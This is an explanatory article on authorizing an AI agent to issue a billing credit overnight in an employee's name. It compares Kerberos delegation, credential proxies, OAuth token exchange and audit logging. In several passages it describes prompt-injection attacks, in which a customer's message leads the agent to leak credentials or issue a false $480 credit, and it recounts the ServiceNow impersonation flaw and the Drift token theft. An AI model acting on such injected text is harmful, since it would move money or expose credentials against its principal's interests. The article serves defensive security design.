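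Suppose the agent runs on a dispute server and the billing system accepts Kerberos tickets. Microsoft's *1.3.3 Protocol Overview* describes the sequence. The dispute server first uses S4U2Self to request a ticket in Maria's name from the Key Distribution Center, proving only its own identity. This ticket is valid only for access to the dispute server itself. The server then uses S4U2Proxy to present that ticket as evidence and request a second ticket for the billing system. The second ticket carries Maria's name and authorization data. The billing system treats the request as hers, on the assumption that the Key Distribution Center authenticated her.

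Microsoft designed S4U2Self for people who had signed in to a service by means other than Kerberos, such as a web form. K5Wiki's *Projects/Services4User*, a project page for the MIT version of Kerberos, notes that the design trusts the service to have authenticated the user. At 02:10 no service has authenticated Maria, but the protocol still works. Microsoft's S4U2Proxy specification states that the user does not request the delegation, has no control over it and cannot detect it.

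The protection comes from Microsoft's limits on S4U2Proxy, which it calls constrained delegation. According to Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions*, each service account has a list of services it may delegate to, and the Key Distribution Center checks the list before it issues a ticket. To start from S4U2Self, without a ticket from the user, a service also needs a flag on its account that only a domain administrator can set. If the dispute server's list contains only the billing system, someone who takes over the server can act as Maria in the billing system but not in the payroll system.

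The list limits where the server can go but, like Auth0's list of connections, doesn't limit whom it can act for. Kerberos lets an administrator control that separately by marking an account as "sensitive and cannot be delegated". The Key Distribution Center then won't issue a ticket that the server could use to act for that person elsewhere. The company could mark its executives' and system administrators' accounts this way and leave Maria's unmarked. This control would be a useful addition to the newer systems. A list of the few people an agent may act for would be even better, since a list of exemptions protects only the people someone remembered to include.

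Microsoft later gave part of the decision to the people who run the billing system. Before Windows Server 2012, they had no way of knowing which services could delegate to it. Now they choose those services themselves. The billing system can also check a marker that shows whether an authentication authority confirmed the user's identity from her own credentials or a service merely asserted it, and can grant or restrict access accordingly. Maria's request at three in the afternoon would then look different from the agent's request in her name at 02:10, which an ordinary OAuth access token does not guarantee. The marker doesn't identify the agent, but it does show that Maria may not have logged in.

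### Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach

Whichever method the company uses, some program gets a working credential. If that program is an agent that also reads customers' complaints, a prompt injection could make it send the credential to a stranger. WorkOS considers handing a token to software fine on trusted infrastructure, but "a real problem inside an agent runtime that reads untrusted text".

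A credential proxy keeps credentials away from the agent by adding them to a request after it has left the agent's environment. In Claude Tag, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Anthropic creates for each Slack thread. When Claude calls an outside system, it sends the request without a credential through a checkpoint called Agent Proxy. The proxy checks the destination against the administrator's rules, fetches the matching credential from a separate store and adds it to the request. The company's stored credentials never enter the sandbox, so a malicious message cannot extract them from the model or any code it runs there.

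Agent Proxy handles only web traffic, so Claude can't use it to connect to a database that uses its own protocol or to an older billing system that has no web interface for software. Requests to GitHub go through a different proxy.

WorkOS has a similar service, called relay, in early access. The agent's program sends WorkOS the address it wants to reach and the user's ID, and WorkOS adds that user's token, makes the call and returns the response. It sends tokens only over encrypted connections and only to hosts that belong to the service being called. But the request to WorkOS still needs the company's API key. If the agent can read that key, it can use any user's account through the relay, even though it never sees the tokens. A customer's message might persuade it to make requests as one of Maria's colleagues. WorkOS advises companies to treat the key as a secret even in a sandbox and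 to keep it out of code and prompts that the agent can see. For overnight disputes, a component outside the agent should add both the key and Maria's ID.

A proxy makes it much harder to steal a bearer token, which a thief could use from anywhere. An agent behind a proxy can still misuse its access, but only while it is running and only through a channel the company controls.

The proxy protects very little within that channel, though. If the agent believes a customer's false statement that a $480 credit was approved, it sends an ordinary request to the billing system. That destination is on the list, so the proxy attaches the credential, as it would for the correct $340. The customer can get the wrong credit without ever seeing the credential. An administrator can set Agent Proxy to allow only certain kinds of web request, which could let an agent read disputes without changing them. But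 an agent that issues credits needs permission to make changes, and a rule about destinations won't stop it from using that permission to issue an incorrect credit.

### ServiceNow and the email address

Every method that lets software name a user depends on a check that the software has the right to do so. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni found a serious flaw in this check at ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as ordering a laptop or resetting a password. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry for the flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

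The flaw was in a channel that let outside chatbots and AI agents send requests to ServiceNow for a user. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret for authenticating the outside software, so the secret did not show which company a request came from, or whether it came from a customer's software at all. AppOmni also found that the channel linked each request to an employee by email address alone and required no further proof of identity. An email address can specify which Maria Ortiz a request concerns, but everyone she has emailed knows it, so it is no evidence that she, or anyone she authorized, sent the request.

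AppOmni considered the second fault the more serious one. The shared secret alone gave an outsider no special privileges, because ServiceNow treated the sender as unknown until the linking step attached an employee's identity. After that, the sender's options depended on which AI agents were available. ServiceNow had supplied an example agent that could create almost any kind of record, and AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, showed that an attacker could use it to gain an administrator's account. ServiceNow later removed that agent. Costello told TechInformed, a technology news site, that the more powerful a company's agents are, the more an attacker can do with a flaw like this.

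He also said that the conversation logs did not show whether someone had faked the user's identity. If the company had used such a channel for billing, the log of a false $480 credit would have looked like a normal conversation with Maria.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. When AppOmni published its findings in January 2026, no attackers were known to have used the flaw, according to Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps*. The design errors are clear without AppOmni's claim that this was the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, which readers can discount because AppOmni sells protection for this kind of software. Auth0 and Google also let software name a user by an identifier that is not secret, but they require a signature from a key specific to each company's software.

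### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens they had stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift's customers had connected it to their other systems, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Salesloft, the sales software company that owned Drift, held the tokens for those connections.

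According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarizes an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took the tokens. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, attributes the link between the GitHub and cloud breaches to Salesloft's practice of keeping deployment secrets in GitHub, which made the security of its cloud depend on that of its code repository.

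Between August 8 and August 18, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, including support cases, where people tend to paste passwords and access keys. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

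Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations whose data may have been exposed. By the time The Hacker News reported Mandiant's findings in September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true number of affected companies is probably between the two, since companies don't always disclose breaches.

The thieves used the chat agent's tokens directly, without having to deceive the agent, and they could have done the same with the tokens of any software with similar connections. A credential proxy between the agent and its tokens would not have helped if the intruders broke into the store behind the proxy.

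Each stored grant exposes only one connection, but the theft exposed a great many because Salesloft held so many tokens. SpecterOps argues that customers thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, when they had actually extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud. A company that uses a token vault likewise extends its trust to the vault's provider. Auth0 correctly tells customers that they will have no database of refresh tokens to leak, but Auth0 holds that database instead. A specialist will probably guard such a store better than a company that built one to run an agent, but the specialist's store is also a more attractive target.

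The limits on each grant still reduced the damage. The thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connected to users' mailboxes, and on August 9 they used those tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Within each company, they could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that the theft had exposed one of its email accounts but had not affected its Salesforce data. If Drift Email had relied on domain-wide delegation with a scope for reading mail, the thieves could have read every mailbox at Elastic.

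Accepting tokens only from known network addresses might have stopped much of the theft. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of addresses. Investigators traced the thieves to other addresses, many of them exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have rejected those requests. Maria's employer could ask for the same restriction in the billing system, so that a token in her name works only from the server where the agent runs.

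Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the client keys it managed. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, so it told them to cancel the keys themselves at each outside service. Before a vendor holds Maria's billing connection overnight, her employer should find out which kind of credential the vendor will store and who can cancel it while she is asleep.

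## Billing systems that offer only a human login

Tokens and vaults are useful only if the billing system accepts credentials from software. Some systems have no programming interface, just a login page and screens for the staff. An agent can issue the $340 credit in such a system only by using those screens the way Maria does.

The agent's software takes a screenshot and sends it to the language model. The model returns an instruction, such as where to click or what to type, and the software carries it out and takes another screenshot. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, works this way, sending screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and getting navigation instructions back. In the billing system, the agent would open the dispute, find the two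 charges, type 340.00 into the credit field and press the button that Maria presses. The system would record the credit as issued by whoever owns the account the agent used to log in.

### What the agent holds

The company could give the agent Maria's password, but that has all the drawbacks OAuth was designed to avoid. It could instead give the agent a saved browser session. When Maria signs in, the billing system puts a cookie in her browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request so that she doesn't have to sign in again for each page. If someone copies the cookie into the agent's browser, the agent can work as Maria without her password or a code from her phone, but a thief who copies the cookie can do the same. The billing system may also end the session after a few idle minutes, so a session saved at 17:00 may be useless by 02:10.

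The agent has to be able to sign in again for overnight access to be reliable. If the billing system requires a code as well as a password, the agent's software needs a way to produce the code.

The company can't limit any of these credentials to duplicate charges, or even to disputes. Unlike an OAuth token, which carries a scope, a password, cookie or code lets the agent do whatever the account allows. The company can instruct the agent to settle only duplicate charges, but the billing system can't enforce that. An agent that reads a prompt injection in a customer's complaint would therefore have full access to Maria's account.

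A programming interface (API) doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues describe a subscriber whose note-taking service has an API but no authorization server. Her only practical option is to copy a permanent API key into the agent's settings. The key gives the agent all-or-nothing access, and she can't see what happens to the key afterwards.

### How companies run software robots at night

Companies faced much of this problem before language models. In robotic process automation (RPA), a program follows a script that operates other programs through their screens, typically to copy data or fill in forms. UiPath, which sells RPA software, distinguishes attended robots, which help an employee at her desk, from unattended robots, which work alone.

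An attended robot runs under the employee's own account and can't run behind a locked screen, so it would be no use to Maria at night. UiPath says such a robot must use only credentials the employee knows and must not do anything she couldn't do herself. If a robot submitted an employee's expense report and then approved it with a more powerful login, the employee could pause the robot after that login and approve any report she liked.

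UiPath recommends that unattended robots run under robot accounts, which don't belong to any person. An administrator stores the logins, and script writers refer to a stored login instead of supplying one. A robot that operates an application through its screens usually needs one login for the Windows machine it runs on and another for the application. In UiPath's example of unattended work, which is close to Maria's case, a robot logs in with nobody present and approves every expense report below a set amount.

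The limit in that example is part of the robot's script, and the login doesn't enforce it. An agent that decides what to do by reading a complaint needs a limit enforced outside the agent, which a robot account doesn't provide.

Companies can also run an unattended robot under an employee's identity. UiPath documents a setting for this, which lets the employee run automations on the company's servers. If Maria's employer did this, the credit would appear under her name. If she changed her password, the robot couldn't log in until someone updated the stored copy, and its repeated attempts could lock her out.

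Dedicated robot accounts also need maintenance, and there is independent evidence that organizations neglect it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, started using RPA in 2018. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), an audit by the GSA Office of Inspector General, found that the program didn't comply with the agency's own security requirements. According to FedScoop, a government technology news site, GSA had not updated its systems' security plans to manage the robots' access, and had removed or modified requirements instead of fixing the problems. Petersen (2024) reports that GSA also had no process for removing retired robots, which is an easy mistake to make because no personnel department reminds anyone to close a robot's account. Four of the audit's seven recommendations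 are still listed as open on the government's oversight website.

### What a second login factor proves

Multi-factor login requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the user knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; or something she is, such as a fingerprint. A thief who learns Maria's password still needs her phone. According to *How does Robot handle Multi-Factor Authentication*, a guide on UiPath's forum, part of the purpose is to stop an attacker from impersonating a user with code. A robot that signs in as Maria is also code impersonating a user, although the company has approved it.

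With many phone codes, the phone and the billing system each calculate a short code from the current time and a secret they share, and the billing system checks that the two codes match. A robot platform can do the same calculation. ServiceNow's *Create an MFA authenticator in RPA Hub* (2025) explains how an administrator sets up codes of six to nine digits so that unattended robots can pass the check. A correct code then shows only that someone has the secret. If the platform stores the secret with the password, an attacker who breaks in gets both, so requiring the code adds little security.

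A certificate preserves more of the protection. UiPath's *Using EntraID users with multifactor authentication (MFA) for unattended robots* describes a virtual smart card, which keeps a cryptographic key in a security chip on the robot's machine. The company configures Microsoft Entra to count the certificate as multi-factor authentication. A thief who steals a password database doesn't get the key, so the sign-in is good evidence of which machine is connecting, though not of who is present. The company needs a card for each user on every virtual machine where the robots run, so five users and ten machines require 50 cards. The cards don't work on servers that run many robots at once, and they help with the billing system only if it accepts sign-ins through Entra.

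Oracle's *Security for Robots* recommends the simpler approach of giving the robot a service account and turning off multi-factor login for it. Microsoft allows this for its own desktop automation product. Microsoft's *MSEntraMachineAlwaysPromptingForPassword error* gives a username and password as an option if the robot's account doesn't have multi-factor login, and tells companies to use a certificate if they can't exempt the account.

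On a robot's own account, having software calculate the code from a secret stored beside the password is not much safer than turning the check off, which leaves the password as the main barrier. Both choices are worse on Maria's account. Turning the check off would expose her account during the day as well, and a calculated code would create a record suggesting that she signed in at 02:10 with her phone in her hand. The robot could instead pause and let her complete the login, which would preserve the meaning of the check but require her to be awake.

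### A separate seat for the agent

The simplest fix is to buy the agent its own paid user account (a "seat"). This has the usual advantages of a separate account, and it may also fit better with rules that require a unique account for each user.

The vendor will probably charge for the seat, and someone has to manage its password and second factor. The robot software may cost extra too. UiPath licenses unattended robots by the slot, so a company that connects four machines with ten slots each needs 40 licenses. A single overnight agent needs only one slot.

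A seat confines the agent to disputes only if the billing system has a role that narrow. If the smallest role that can issue credits can also change customers' addresses, the agent will be able to change addresses too.

### A gateway that can only settle a case

The company could instead put a small program, a gateway, between the agent and the billing system. The gateway keeps the login and offers the agent a single operation, "settle case". A credential proxy adds a login to whatever permitted request the agent makes, whereas the gateway accepts nothing except a case to settle. For the double charge, it would work like this:

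1. The agent sends the gateway a case number and an amount, $340.
2. The gateway checks that the case is an open dispute and that the amount is within the limit.
3. The gateway signs in, opens the case, enters the credit and presses the button, following a fixed script.
4. The gateway reads the confirmation screen and tells the agent whether the credit went through.

The agent never has the password or the cookie, and it can't change an address because the gateway has no operation for that. It still needs the text of the dispute, which the company could supply through a nightly export. This design is in effect UiPath's expense robot with an agent submitting the requests, and it is the most convincing of the fixes for a system with no programming interface.

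The gateway's script breaks when the vendor moves a button, and someone has to fix it. If the screen freezes just after the gateway submits a $340 credit, the gateway has to check the account before it retries, because the first credit may have gone through and a second would bring the total to $680. The gateway also holds a full login, so anyone who breaks into it can do whatever the account allows. It will also pass on a well-formed request for the wrong amount unless it checks the request against the facts of the case.

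### Limits that the website enforces

The operator of the billing system could remove the need for a gateway by giving agents a separate means of access. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype website that does this. A user assigns each agent a trust level, chooses which data it may see, and asks an authorization service to create a session key for it. The service gives the agent that key once and refuses any repeated request.

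To log in, the agent reads a 32-digit random number from the website and combines it with the key in a calculation. The website gets the key from the authorization service, repeats the calculation and compares the results. This identifies the login as an agent's and shows which trust level applies.

The keys also expire, but they can last long enough for some overnight work. In Kim and Kim's example settings, a high-trust agent has 24 hours to use its key, a medium-trust agent has 12 and a low-trust agent has six. If Maria created a key at five in the afternoon, a high-trust or medium-trust agent could still use it at 02:10. The high-trust agent would have to authenticate again two hours after starting.

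Kim and Kim ran five trials of each condition. The website accepted every valid login and rejected every invalid one, and it gave a low-trust agent a user's email address but not the phone number. Logging in and retrieving the permitted data took a little over two minutes on average, a delay that hardly matters for overnight work. But the agent made only a mock purchase, and the tests covered which data fields an agent could read, not whether the website could allow a $340 credit and refuse one for $480. The larger obstacle is that the billing system's operator has to build support for this, and an operator that has never built a programming interface may be slow to do so.

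### Permission from the company that runs the system

If Maria's employer runs the billing system, the employer can decide whether to let an agent use it. If an outside vendor runs it, Maria's permission may not be enough, because the vendor may have its own rules about automated access.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns a similar conflict. Amazon's customers used the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to shop in their own accounts. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the browser's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart.

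Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court threw the order out on August 4.

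The appeals court held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Only the browser on the user's machine contacted Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, which did not count as accessing Amazon's servers. The assistant couldn't be the one accessing them either, because the law applies to persons and the court considered the assistant a tool. The judges also worried that ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

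Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The injunction therefore remains lifted, and the August ruling sends the case back to the district court.

The ruling is of limited help to Maria's employer. An overnight agent is likely to run on a server, and if an AI company operates that server, the company's own computers contact the billing system. Ropes & Gray thinks this design could lead to a different result, and Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid such direct connections. The court also noted that Comet's assistant depends on the user's direction as well as on instructions from Perplexity, but Maria gives no directions at 02:10.

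The employer is more likely to get into trouble over its contract. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue users. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data did not violate the anti-hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. Inventing an employee to get the agent a seat would be a bad idea because it could also breach a user agreement.

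Maria's employer should get the vendor's written permission before the agent's first night of work and tell the vendor which account the agent will use. The vendor may refuse or charge more. But a vendor that discovers the agent from its traffic may lock the account, and if the account is Maria's, she won't be able to work in the morning.

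## Recording both the employee and the agent

If the billing system accepts tokens, one token can identify both Maria, whose authority is being used, and the agent using it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, South (2025) argues that this kind of delegation should replace impersonation. South thinks OAuth already works well for agents that act inside one company while the user waits, but less well for agents that act later or across several companies. Maria's agent is in the second group because it acts about nine hours later.

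None of this helps when an agent signs in through a login page because, as South points out, agents that use a website's screens bypass the controls built for APIs.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

OAuth Token Exchange, the companion standard by Jones and colleagues, lets a program trade the tokens it has for a new one. For the overnight credit, the exchange would work like this:

1. The agent's software gets a token that represents Maria, perhaps by using her refresh token. This is the subject token.
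2. The software gets a second token that represents the agent. This is the actor token.
3. The software sends both to the authorization server and says that it wants to use the result at the billing system.
4. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a new token.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its request for the $340 credit.

Without its signature and times, the new token could look like this:

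```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "billing-system",
  "sub": "maria.ortiz",
  "scope": "billing-cases-write",
  "act": { "sub": "dispute-agent" }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the system meant to accept it. The outer "sub" (subject) field identifies Maria, and the "sub" inside the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent.

The standard makes the actor token optional. If the software leaves it out, the server can issue only an impersonation token, with Maria as the subject and no actor. Even when the software sends both tokens, the new token may not identify both parties, because Jones and colleagues leave that to the server's policy. A successful exchange doesn't guarantee delegation, so a company that wants it should inspect a token its server has issued.

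Another field, "may_act", helps the server decide whether this agent may act for Maria. Her subject token could include `"may_act": { "sub": "dispute-agent" }`. The server would compare that name with the one in the actor token and could refuse any other program that presented Maria's token. But "may_act" is optional too, and it only identifies the permitted actor. It has no place for a $500 limit or a separate expiry time, so it can't replace a mandate.

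The exchange is also a one-time event, so canceling Maria's original token may not cancel one that the server has already issued from it. Jones and colleagues allow a system to pass on cancellations but don't require it. The tokens in their examples last between a minute and an hour, and a minute or two should be enough for a single credit.

### Naming the agent on the consent screen

Token exchange begins with a token for Maria, but the standard doesn't specify how the software gets one or how she agrees to this particular agent. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) propose adding the agent to the ordinary OAuth consent process. Both work at WSO2, which makes identity software.

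The client sends Maria's browser to the authorization server with an extra parameter, `requested_actor`, that identifies the agent. The server checks that it recognizes the agent. It can then show Maria a screen with the client's name, the agent's name and the requested scopes. When she agrees, the server issues a temporary code linked to her, the client and the agent.

To redeem the code, the client must also send an `actor_token`, which proves the agent's identity. The server compares that identity with the one Maria approved and refuses the request if they differ. If they match, it issues an access token with Maria in `sub` and the agent in `act`. A client therefore can't get Maria's consent for the dispute agent and use that consent to run a different agent.

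The consent screen is the weak point, because a server could follow the proposal without ever showing Maria the agent's name. Senarath and Dissanayaka say that the server "MAY" display the screen and that the screen "SHOULD" identify the agent. In internet standards, "MAY" means optional and "SHOULD" means recommended. A company that wants evidence of Maria's consent should require the screen and keep a copy of its text.

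In the proposal, the process starts when the billing system refuses a request from the agent. At 02:10 that would be too late to ask Maria, so the company would have to start the process before she goes home.

The latest revision, from August 2025, expired in February 2026 without becoming a standard, but vendors can still build it into products. In the first version, Senarath (2025) called the parameters `requested_agent` and `agent_token` and defined a new type of token request for them. Senarath and Dissanayaka changed both names six days later, and the August revision uses OAuth's ordinary request for redeeming a code. A server built for one set of names may not recognize the other, so developers need to check which version a product follows.

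### Using the client field to identify the agent

An access token can also identify both parties without an "act" field. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as an OAuth client with its own identity. The token then identifies the agent in its "client_id" field and Maria in "sub". This approach is attractive because many access tokens already contain both fields.

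The proposal also has better prospects than the consent extension. People from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta helped write the proposal. By September 2026, an Internet Engineering Task Force working group had adopted the work of Kasselman and colleagues and replaced their draft with its own.

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, objects that the client field often doesn't identify the agent. Suppose Maria's employer buys a platform that registers once with the authorization server and then runs three agents, for disputes, overdue invoices and mail. All three would have the same "client_id", so an investigator couldn't tell which one issued a credit. McGuinness proposes keeping the client, the person and the agent in separate fields, and having the billing system base its decision on the person and the agent together.

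McGuinness is right about shared platforms, but if the employer runs one dispute agent with its own registration, the client field is enough, and the billing system is more likely to support that field.

### The $340 credit in the billing log

If an auditor asks about the credit three weeks later, the answers will depend on which kind of token the agent used and what the billing system did with it.

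| Auditor's question | Impersonation | Delegation | Delegation, but the system ignores the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the log? | Maria Ortiz, 02:10, $340 | Maria Ortiz, through dispute-agent, 02:10, $340 | Maria Ortiz, 02:10, $340 |
| Whose authority did the request use? | Maria's | Maria's | Maria's |
| Did Maria or the agent issue the credit? | The log can't settle it | The agent | The log can't settle it |
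| Did Maria approve this credit? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the company owe the customer $340? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Under impersonation, the auditor has to look outside the billing system. The authorization server may have a record of the agent's software requesting the token, particularly if the software had to prove its own identity first. Jones and colleagues note that parts of the identity system may have information about an impersonation, but the standard doesn't require them to. The agent's own logs may also show that it was working on the case at 02:10. If neither record has survived, the auditor has only Maria's statement that she was asleep.

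Delegation lets an auditor see who acted, but a credit that the agent issued because of a prompt injection would look the same as a legitimate one. To find the cause, the auditor would need the customer's message and a record of what the agent did with it.

Companies are likely to overlook the last column of the table. Software that reads these tokens normally skips any field it doesn't recognize. An older billing system would check the signature, find Maria in "sub", accept the scope and write her name in the log. The entry would be the same as under impersonation, even though the authorization server and the agent had both worked correctly. The billing system also couldn't apply a lower limit to the agent than to Maria, because it would treat the request as hers.

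The auditor might still be able to identify the agent, because many tokens include a unique ID. If the billing system logs that ID and the authorization server keeps a record of the tokens it issues, the auditor can match the two. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an ID or a hash (a short code calculated from the token) rather than the token itself, because someone who reads the log could reuse a token that is still valid.

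Before the first night, the company can find out which column applies by having the agent issue a small test credit and reading the entry. If the agent's name is missing, the gateway or other software that submits the credit could add the name and the token's ID to the comment field. This is crude, and the billing system can't enforce anything based on a comment, but it keeps the information next to the amount.

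### When one agent hands the credit to another

The company might divide the work between two agents. The dispute agent reads the complaint and decides on a credit, and a payment agent issues it. The dispute agent sends the payment agent its token, and the payment agent exchanges it for a new one to use at the billing system. The new token can record both agents by placing one "act" field inside another:

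```
"sub": "maria.ortiz",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "dispute-agent" }
}
```

The outer actor is making the current request, and the inner one acted earlier. With more agents, the nesting would go deeper. Jones and colleagues allow the billing system to consider only Maria and the payment agent when it decides whether to accept the credit. The dispute agent's name is included for information, so the employer can't rely on it to enforce a rule that the payment agent may issue only credits the dispute agent has reviewed.

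This restriction is justified because the billing system can check only one signature, that of the server that issued the final token. If the employer's own server issued every token, that signature is good evidence of the whole chain. If another company runs the payment agent and its server issued the final token, the billing system has only that company's assertion that the dispute agent was involved. A dishonest server could invent the earlier step, and even an honest one could omit it, because the standard has no common rules for building, preserving or checking a chain, as *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

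A server that follows the standard can still sign a false chain, because the standard requires it to validate the subject token and the actor token but not to check that they come from the same job. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent that has kept a token for Maria from one job and a token for the payment agent from another. If the attacker submits them together while both are valid, the server may issue a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. Checking "may_act" would block an agent that Maria's token doesn't list, but not a listed agent whose token came from a different job.

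Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would give later systems more to check. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) would have each server sign a receipt when it adds an actor. The receipts travel with the token, and each new one includes a hash of the one before it, so removing or altering an earlier receipt breaks the link. The billing system could then check the dispute agent's step against the key of the server that recorded it. In the stronger versions of the design by Prasad and colleagues, each agent signs its own step. The token carries a cryptographic summary, while the authorization server keeps the detailed evidence. This makes tokens smaller, but an auditor depends on that server to retain and provide the evidence.

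McGuinness acknowledges that receipts don't protect against an attacker who controls the server that issues the final token, and that they don't prove what scope an earlier token had. They also add little when all the tokens come from one trusted server. Maria's employer would probably do better to run both agents through its own authorization server than to adopt either design, at least for credits of this size.

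Knowing which agents took part also doesn't show how much authority each one passed on. South warns that agents can delegate to other agents without any clear way to narrow the authority at each step. The dispute agent needs the payment agent to issue one credit of $340, but a token scoped for writing to billing cases would let the payment agent do much more. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (Liu, 2026) proposes that each step should preserve what the user originally authorized while restricting what the next agent may do.

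### Log entries and signed evidence

A log entry is the billing system's own record of what it did. That is enough for most purposes, but the entry can be wrong from the start. In the ServiceNow flaw, the system accepted a false identity and its logs did not show that the identity was false. Someone with enough access to the billing system might also change an entry later. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, so that a later change leaves a trace, but this does not show whether the original entry was correct.

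Signed evidence can connect the details of one action to an approval in a way that people outside the billing system can check. For the overnight credit, the company could produce it in four steps:

1. In the afternoon, the approver signs the mandate, which has its own ID.
2. At 02:10, a service separate from the agent checks the proposed credit against the mandate.
3. The service puts the case number, the customer, the amount and a hash of the mandate into one record and signs it.
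4. The billing system issues the credit and stores the signed record with its confirmation.

If someone later changes $340 to $480 in the record, the signature will no longer match, nor will the hash if someone substitutes a more generous mandate. The agent must not have the signing key, because an attacker who misled it could then get it to sign anything.

Several designs supply parts of this. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a signed record of a decision to grant or refuse access. Such a record could prove that the company's checking service allowed the credit, but not that a person had approved the rule behind the decision.

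Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which accompany a request as it moves between the internal parts of a system. Unlike Maria's ordinary access token, a transaction token can include the amount, so someone who steals it in transit can't use it for a larger credit. But if a false claim has already led the agent to request $480, the transaction token will protect the wrong amount.

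Signed evidence also can't show that a person approved an exact case and amount unless they decided on that case. If Maria approved a duplicate-charge mandate in the afternoon, the record can prove that she approved its limits and that the checking service found the $340 credit to be within them. It can't prove that she approved the credit itself, because she never saw it.

For credits of a few hundred dollars, a tamper-evident log and a separately stored copy of the mandate are probably enough, because an employee who wanted to hide a bad credit would have to alter both. Signatures are worth adding when the payment is larger or harder to reverse, or when another company has to rely on the record.

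### The minimum record for the overnight credit

Whichever token the company uses, it should be able to produce these eight items for every credit the agent issues:

| Item | Entry for this case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Maria Ortiz | The token's subject |
| Agent | dispute-agent | The token's actor or client field |
| Approver | Maria, if she approved the limits herself; otherwise the person who did | The mandate |
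| Mandate | Its ID and version | The system that stores mandates |
| Case | The dispute number | The billing system |
| Amount | $340 | The billing system |
| Time | 02:10, with the date and time zone | The billing system |
| Result | Credit issued, with a confirmation number | The billing system |

The token supplies only the first two. The approver needs a separate entry because Maria's manager might set the limits for an agent that works under Maria's name, and an auditor would then have questions for the manager. The mandate's version matters because someone may change the limits the next morning, and the auditor needs the limits that applied at 02:10.

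The company should also record refused and failed attempts. Ten refused requests for $600 on the same case would strongly suggest that somebody was trying to mislead the agent, even though no money moved.

Few billing systems are likely to have a field for every item, so the company can keep the full record elsewhere and link it to the billing entry by confirmation number. Comparing the two sets of records each morning would also reveal a credit that the agent requested once and the billing system issued twice.

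## Setting limits before the employee leaves

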